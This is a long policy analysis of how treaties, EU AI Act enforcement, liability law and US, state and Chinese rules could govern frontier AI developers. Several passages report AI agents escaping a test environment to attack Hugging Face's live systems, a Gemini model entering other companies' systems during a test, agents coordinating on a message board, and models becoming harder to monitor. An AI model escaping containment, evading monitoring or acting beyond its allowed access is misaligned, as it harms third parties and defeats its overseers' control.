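The Convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all the Parties. The Conference can point out problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. It can also review the effects of a Party's declaration about private companies. If a government promised "other appropriate measures" and then published only a leaflet, the Conference could recommend that it do more. Its recommendations are not binding, but the Council of Europe expects Parties to take them into account in good faith.

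The Conference may not meet often. The Council of Europe's Secretary General can convene it only when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. With five Parties, the minimum for the treaty to take effect, a majority is three. An amendment takes effect only when every Party has accepted it, so the Conference could not close a loophole if a Party that was using it objected.

Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public sector and in private companies. If Norway became a Party in January 2028, its first report would be due by January 2030, by which time a frontier developer would probably have replaced its best model several times. Unlike the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty, the Conference has no inspectors, so it would depend on what governments chose to tell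 it. But it can work with non-governmental organisations, which could point out omissions in the reports.

National oversight bodies are the check closest to a developer. Article 26 requires each Party to have bodies with enough independence, expertise, resources and power to oversee compliance with the treaty. A government can give the job to an existing regulator, such as its data-protection authority, or to a ministry office that can work independently in practice. The treaty does not list the powers these bodies need. A body that could demand a developer's test results might achieve a good deal, but one in a country that relied on voluntary pledges might have nothing to enforce.

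If one Party believes another has neglected its duties, the two must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method that both accept. They can ask the Conference for help, but its view is only advisory. The treaty gives no court automatic authority over such disputes, and individuals cannot use it to complain to an international body. Governments rarely bring formal cases about how another state treats its own residents, because a case loses them goodwill and has little benefit for them.

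A Party can withdraw by notifying the Secretary General, without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect three months later. Few governments would need to withdraw while the duties remain so loose. The right to withdraw would matter more if the Parties agreed on stricter duties, because a government could leave as soon as it found them inconvenient.

### The route through Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights cannot find a state in breach of the AI convention, but it could use the treaty to interpret human-rights law, as Stoyanova suggests. It can do this even with treaties the state has not accepted. In 2008 it ruled for a union of Turkish municipal workers after the Turkish courts had annulled the union's collective agreement. The court relied partly on the European Social Charter, although Turkey had not accepted the Charter's articles on unions. It could therefore cite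 the AI convention in a case against France, which has not signed it.

Bogdan Bărbulescu complained that his employer had monitored his private messages. A worker whose employer used an AI model to do this would first have to go through the national courts, then apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of the final decision. The judges might consider Article 16 of the AI convention in deciding whether the state should have required a risk assessment. As in Bărbulescu's case, a judgment against the state would bind only the state, so the employer and the model's developer would not have to do anything.

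Climate litigation suggests that the European Court of Human Rights can use a loose treaty to set specific requirements for states. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target. In April 2024, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, the court found that serious gaps in Switzerland's climate law violated the right to private and family life. The judges drew on the UN climate treaties and set out what an adequate law should contain, including a timetable for cutting emissions.

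The court also let the association sue, although it rejected the claims of four individual women because climate change had not harmed any of them severely enough. Allowing associations to sue could help with frontier AI, where a dangerous training run threatens everyone and no particular victim can come forward. However, the judges tied their ruling on associations to the special features of climate change. They also had decades of scientific evidence on warming, and a court would have much less evidence in a case about loss of control over a model.

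The Council of Europe's AI convention creates no new human-rights obligations, but the European Court of Human Rights could probably still cite it when interpreting existing ones. The vague wording is a bigger problem, since a duty to require testing "where appropriate" gives a judge little help in deciding whether a government should have required it. The court also hears cases only against Council of Europe members, so it could not rule on how the United States supervises its developers.

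### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order changes and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three as escalating steps.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company selling a frontier model in the EU skipped its tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand the company's documents, including its model report and test records. The Commission can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if its tests were adequate. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and it may be hard to tell from documents alone whether the company ran its tests properly.

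If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Until August 2026 the Commission could not require a company to allow an evaluation. When it wanted to examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, it depended on the company's offer of access, as The Decoder pointed out in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

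*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the European Commission can now demand from a company, including the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that the company cannot make the model too slow to test. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, because the company could otherwise learn the regulator's questions and train later models to answer them well.

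The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert has shared owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. This protects the evaluation's independence, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The Commission can still appoint people with these links, so it should have some candidates.

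Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to change its conduct. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, allows three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative that a foreign provider must appoint in the EU;
- safeguards, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
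- restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. If the Commission wants the company to add safeguards against biological misuse, it would therefore normally have to evaluate the model first. It can still fine the company for breaching Article 55. It can also discuss the problem with the company and make any safeguards the company offers legally binding.

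In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission skip these steps and order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs a reason for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and initial evidence of a breach. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a power to block a release, and it depends on the Commission learning about the danger in time. Since the developer's model report may arrive only at release or shortly afterwards, the warning would often have to come from another source.

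### What a fine would cost

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses to give access to a model, or ignores a request or an order. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

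0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

A maximum fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. If the company's sales have doubled since the year used to calculate the fine, the maximum equals less than six days of current sales. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate to the breach, so it would rarely impose the maximum. A developer that expected to gain several months on its competitors by releasing early might decide to risk the fine.

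Losing the market would probably cost more. If a fifth of the company's sales came from the EU, three months without them would cost €1 billion, and some customers would not come back. But the order would cut off every European hospital, bank and software firm that relied on the model, so the Commission would face heavy pressure not to issue it, and developers know that.

Fines also take time. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, let its outside lawyers examine the file, and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the court can also increase it. For comparison, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. By the time a fine on a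 frontier developer became final, the company would probably have stopped selling the model.

### The first four months

The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit is small for the number of companies it must supervise. The Office can draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and on its new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

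The Office sent its first information requests in August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler says the Office was very cooperative before August but now expects companies to have their documents ready.

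The Commission's public statements became tougher in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on the 11th that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, which it had not previously said in connection with particular incidents. A week later Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended in such cases.

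In November, the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. According to Uuk, who writes a newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

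Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That theory would avoid the dispute over whether the companies had to report the incidents, but not the larger one over whether the research exemption covers the incidents.

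Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to support every step up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The Commission has good reason to prepare its first case carefully, since losing in court on the research exemption would weaken every later case. The request for verification seems more important, because the Commission cannot judge a company's replies well without some way to check them.

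Information can also come from outside the companies' official replies. The Commission has opened three channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | Can they stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone, about AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Channel for businesses | Companies that build on a general-purpose model, about the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider, including contractors and shareholders | Yes |

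The AI Office supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. A member of the public could therefore complain that a developer's own chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine, but could not use the complaint tool to report that the developer tested the underlying model poorly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that both complaint channels require identification.

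The whistleblower tool is the most likely to reveal what a developer does before release. The Commission launched it in November 2025, and it accepts reports in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A researcher who knew that managers had ignored a failed test could report this before the model went on sale. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but an engineer in San Francisco could hardly rely on that protection against an American employer. Anonymity may be the engineer's only real safeguard, and in a small team colleagues might soon work out who made the report.

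### Late authorities and postponed rules

The AI Office supervises the models, but national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them, such as software for screening job applicants. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

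The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaching EU law, which no Party can do to another under the Convention. If the government ignores a first judgment, the court can fine it. In May 2025 the Commission decided to sue Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain because they still had not appointed or properly empowered their regulators under the Digital Services Act, about fifteen months after the deadline.

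Authorities will have little to enforce against high-risk systems for some time, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on it in May 2026. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the Act's requirements as stable in kind but volatile in timing. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, effective 2 December 2026.

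The postponement did not change frontier developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55. It mainly affects people on whom other companies use AI. If a bank starts using a frontier model to assess loan applications in early 2027, neither the bank nor its software supplier will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet. The system could remain exempt after the new deadline, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

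The technical standards were late, which gave companies a reasonable case for a delay. But the EU took only about eight months to push back the central part of its AI law by more than a year. A treaty could make such delays harder by committing governments to dates. The Convention sets no dates for protecting people from private companies, and once it is in force, the EU may have to do little more than describe the delay in its first report.

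### Compensation after harm

Private lawsuits do not depend on the AI Office's staffing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Proving a defect in a model with billions of numerical settings would be very difficult, so the directive makes it easier for claimants. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and, if the developer refuses, presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link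 to the damage, is likely.

If a health app built on a frontier model advised someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the patient could sue the app's maker and possibly also the frontier developer, as the maker of a defective component. If the developer were outside the EU, the patient might be able to sue its EU representative or the company that imported the product. A finding by the AI Office that the developer had skipped required tests could help the patient's case, and private lawsuits could in turn support the office's enforcement.

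The directive has large gaps for AI. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or a company's losses. In most countries a developer can also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could be unusually strong for frontier models, because even their makers cannot fully explain how they work. A developer that had tested carefully and found nothing would have a good argument. The defence might also protect a developer whose whole industry had neglected to develop the right test.

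The AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that require proof of fault, including discrimination claims. If a company had broken a relevant duty, the court would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants still rely on each member state's ordinary liability law, under which they usually have to prove that causal link themselves.

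Neither directive would have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in. The first lets only individuals claim, and only for products on the market. The second would have helped with proof in European courts, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, brought the first government lawsuit over the incident. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

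The case concerns how OpenAI secured and monitored models it was still testing, decisions that the AI Act may not cover. Whether a model was on the European market does not matter to an American court. The lawsuit could also cost OpenAI more than a breach of California's law on frontier developers, which limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems, and OpenAI could argue that nobody had reason to expect it. California could reply that the company was testing the models' hacking ability because it thought they might be dangerous. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeds, it will be much harder for developers to use when agents escape in future.

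## Can one market's law govern developers based elsewhere?

The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese. The AI Act covers them once they enter the European market. It gives the AI Office much less power over a company that keeps a model out of Europe, publishes its weights from another country or never sells anything. Developers' home governments have more direct power, and in 2026 the United States used it without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

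### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A San Francisco company with no European office must therefore comply once it sells access to a customer in Lyon. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include selling access through an online interface, putting a model into a phone app, and uploading its weights to a public repository.

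The Act reaches further for AI systems, because it also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a credit score calculated in Lagos that a European lender relies on. This rule applies to systems and does not mention models, so it would cover the company that built the scoring software, but probably not the developer of the model inside it.

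If a foreign toymaker ignores EU law, an inspector can go after the importer. The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act has importers and distributors only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Instead, the EU AI Act's *Article 54* requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative must:

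- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years;
- answer the AI Office's requests and cooperate with it;
- end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why if the provider is breaking the Act.

The last duty makes the representative a possible source of warnings, although a company that depends on the developer for fees may be slow to give them. The EU has used representatives before, and Friedl (2025), a lawyer, traces the idea through its laws on personal data, online platforms and medical devices. Fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, not its representative, so even with a representative in Europe, the AI Office may have no assets there to collect from.

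Contracts extend the Act's influence beyond its legal scope. Okoro and Radeljić describe European customers who pass requirements on to foreign suppliers through audit clauses and procurement questionnaires. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, might refuse to buy a model without test results. But a frontier developer can usually set the terms for its customers, so this pressure works better on small suppliers.

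### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide although no other government requires them to. For example, the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone everywhere in 2023 because making two versions was not worthwhile. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

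- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them meets the others too.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital.
- Companies find it too difficult or expensive to have different versions for different markets.

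Other governments may also copy EU rules into their own law. Chun and colleagues cite the right to be forgotten in the Philippines' Data Privacy Act as an example. That act dates from 2012, four years before the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it must have followed older European law.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The EU has about 450 million consumers, who will not move away because of a model's safety rules. Its duties for frontier models are stricter than most others. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined nineteen other jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer, and found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of them. The EU's enforcement capacity is weaker, because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

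The fifth condition is the most contested. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that companies can divide AI compliance between markets more easily than data protection compliance. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed their data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe. Iradukunda disagrees, arguing that signatories will follow the Code of Practice worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

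One market's law can change some of a developer's practices worldwide, but not all of them. A developer that secures its model weights against theft to comply with EU law secures them for everyone. Dangerous-capability tests also produce one set of results for all markets. But a developer can easily add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens only for European accounts. Apple did something similar in March 2024, when it allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU but not in the United States. A filter limited to Europe would protect Europeans poorly, because someone elsewhere could use the unfiltered version to make a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

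The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents in tests of their models. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had already announced much of what the Code requires. Showing a Brussels effect would require finding a safeguard that a developer introduced for Europe and then applied everywhere. Developers rarely explain their safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to identify one.

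### Models that arrive late or not at all

Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules, and released them in spring 2025. From September 2024, Meta's licences for its Llama models that handle images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others built on those models.

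All three cases began before the AI Act's duties for frontier models took effect in August 2025, and mainly concerned other laws. There is little public evidence that those duties have kept a frontier model out of Europe. The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so a company that delays one may be waiting for its own lawyers or using the delay to press for looser rules.

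The AI Office cannot make a company release a model, but it has some influence over a company that withholds one. If the company sells an older model in the EU, the Office can supervise that model and fine the company up to a maximum based on its worldwide turnover. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU but a European firm builds the developer's model into a product for sale there, the firm counts as the model's provider. The firm would then have duties it could hardly meet, such as documenting a training run it had no part in, so it would probably choose another model.

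### Weights that anyone can download

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models. Making a model available for Europeans to download places it on the EU market. The Act exempts openly licensed models from some duties, including appointing a representative, but not if they have systemic risk. On paper, therefore, a Chinese developer that publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as OpenAI.

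The EU's AI Office would struggle to enforce the AI Act against a Chinese developer that has released its model's weights. It can fine the developer, but Chinese courts are unlikely to help it collect. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, but the order would not bind people who already have copies. It could also ask the platforms that host the weights to remove them, which would make the model harder to find but would not eliminate it.

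Italy's experience with DeepSeek suggests that a country can act against a foreign developer's app while the underlying model remains available. In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data. The companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The model's weights remained free to download, and other companies could run it on their own servers.

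European businesses are easier to regulate than the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is:

6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25

Fine-tuning normally uses far less, so a German company that adapts a Chinese model to its own documents would rarely become a provider. It would still have to comply with the rules for its product. If it sells software for screening job applicants, for example, those would include the high-risk rules once they start. That gives a regulator some control over commercial uses. Product-safety law does not reach a criminal who downloads the model to write malicious software, and the police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law after the fact.

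### Companies with nothing to sell

A frontier developer might never enter the European market. The American company Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, initially planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. A developer could also work only for its own government, or use its models to trade shares.

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models apply only to providers, so it could not demand documents from such a company. The Office could read what the company published, ask the company's government for information and warn European firms that might be at risk. Some environmental treaties restrict trade with countries outside them, but an import ban would not hurt a company that exports nothing. Only the government of the country where the company has its offices, staff and data centres could require it to run a test or stop a training run.

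### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tried to weaken the EU's digital rules. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Later that month, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. In November, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

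The dispute grew after the Commission fined X in December 2025. The US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, and the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who oversaw digital policy. In February 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the Commission of a long campaign to censor American speech. Most of this pressure concerned the rules on online platforms rather than the AI Act.

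The European Commission responded publicly that the EU's laws were not open to negotiation. In July 2025 it published the Code and refused to pause the AI Act. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, and attributed the proposal to problems that companies and others had raised in consultations that year. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year delay. The frontier developers' duties stayed in place, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on time in August 2026.

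According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht argues that foreign technology rules once worked partly because few politicians noticed them, but that politicians do notice rules on AI. In his view, countries without a frontier developer should therefore concentrate on how companies use AI within their borders. The first large fine on an American developer will be a better test of his argument than the Commission's statements. If the Commission expects a fine to provoke tariffs, it may prefer to accept promises from developers instead, and developers can anticipate that.

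### Rules in the developers' home jurisdictions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The 50,000-chip training run in the earlier example would pass the EU's threshold after 5.8 days and California's after about 58. But SB 53 counts the computing power a company intends to use, so it would apply from the start of the run, whether or not the company planned to sell the model.

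The fullest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within a day if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also assess the risk of a catastrophe from their internal use of their models and send the office a summary, normally every three months. This requirement is clearer than anything in the AI Act about models that only staff use. However, the developer writes the assessment, can propose a different schedule and decides what the summary includes. A company like Safe Superintelligence might train a very large model and still not have to publish a framework, because it has no revenue.

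SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Most of its definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One definition instead covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' message board might have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed that it met either condition.

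New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and sets higher penalties for repeated violations. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers, all of which a draft federal bill could have overridden.

Congress has since become less hostile to state laws. The first draft of a federal AI bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act of July would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan's November revision made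 the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies the same month.

By early December Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would not start for eighteen months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

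China's main rules on generative AI, the August 2023 interim measures, are closer to a market rule. They apply to companies offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and internal use. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 1,000 sampled questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them, but much of what it tests for is political or otherwise unlawful content. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very capable model and publish its weights for foreign users without the measures requiring it to test, for example, whether the model helps with bioweapons. The Chinese government can also influence companies in ways it need not make public.

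The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Starting to train; release for transparency reports | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same developers | A frontier model developed, released or running at least partly in New York | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
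| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, in the July text | Training | Transparency, incident reports, independent verification; no binding safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Developers of advanced models | Planned release | Independent evaluation and approval before release | No release without approval |
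| SAFE AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Developers of frontier models | Internal use or release | Government testing, binding safety standards, possible limits on capability growth | The government can block release; developers are liable for some harm to others |
| Interim measures, China (in force) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Offering the service | Lawful training data, content controls, security assessment for influential services | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |

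For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum is 3%. SB 53's advantages are that it applies during training and internal use and that California's attorney general can sue a Californian company in a local court.

### What Washington did without a statute

In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted access to three frontier models without a law specific to AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,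 OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got permission for a general release in July.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted eighteen days. The EU's AI Office would have had to give a company about that long just to reply to its preliminary findings, although it too can order interim measures in an emergency.

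The government acted this quickly under a secret framework for reviewing models, so neither developers nor the public could know what would lead to a restriction. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, warns that a president could use such a system to reward friendly companies and punish others. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified. But the government was in court with Anthropic over military contracts at the time, which made its motives hard to judge. In August, a group of senators made a milder version of the complaint. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a public process based in statute.

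The government has since obtained promises from the companies as well. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. They are to hire the auditors by 31 December and set control standards in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor inside a company could see decisions about training and internal use that no European regulator sees. But unless Congress makes the promises legally binding, the companies can stop cooperating without breaking any law.

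### Could home governments do it alone?

The case for relying on developers' home governments is that there are few of them. Schwab and colleagues note that most of the leading models are built in the United States and China. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but by outside estimates neither company had trained a model above California's threshold by July 2026. Two national laws could therefore cover nearly all frontier training, including the training of models that nobody sells. Companies could not easily escape these laws by building data centres abroad, since a law can apply to a company wherever its chips are. A treaty among fifty countries would add little direct control, because most of them have no frontier developer.

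Laws in the United States and China would still depend on what each government wanted. The United States has no federal statute yet, and China's published rules mostly concern services to its own public. Either government could loosen its rules to help its companies compete, and people elsewhere would share the risks but have no say. The June export controls show the difference in interests, since Washington was deciding who could be trusted with an American model and European users had no part in the decision.

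Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and a regulator limited how much computing power American companies could add each year, the companies would point out that their Chinese competitors had no such limit, and the regulator would be under pressure to raise it. Chinese officials considering a limit would have the same worry about American competitors. A treaty could help if each government accepted the limit on condition that the other did, and if each could check that the other was complying. Even a strict domestic law cannot offer that assurance.

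A treaty could also require a government to warn others when a model under its control causes an incident abroad, and prevent it from quietly abandoning a minimum standard. The companies' duties would still come from domestic law. The EU's market rules would still have a separate use, because they can impose duties on American and Chinese developers that want to sell in Europe, even when their own governments do not.

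The Council of Europe's Convention on AI sets no limits on training and provides for no inspections. The United States has signed but not ratified it. China was not among the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it, and has not signed it. An agreement between just the United States and China could matter more for frontier training than the Convention and its 21 signatures, though such an agreement would be much harder to negotiate.

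## What became of earlier Council of Europe treaties on technology?

Before the AI convention, the Council of Europe opened three major treaties on new technology: Convention 108 on personal data in 1981, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine in 1997 and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001. All three took effect, and European companies now have duties that match many of the treaties' principles. But those duties come from national or EU law, and legislators wrote much of that law before the corresponding treaty or many years after it.

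| | Convention 108 | Oviedo Convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1981 | April 1997 | November 2001 |
| Entered into force | October 1985 | December 1999 | July 2004 |
| States that have joined | 55 | 29 | 84 |
| Major states outside | United States, China, India, Japan | United States, China, Germany, United Kingdom | China, India, Russia |
| Monitoring | A committee that gives advice but cannot investigate a Party | Parties explain their laws if the Secretary General asks | A committee that assesses how Parties apply particular articles |
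| Main route to companies | National data laws, then EU law | Medical law and EU rules on drug trials | National criminal procedure |

### Personal data: from principles to fines

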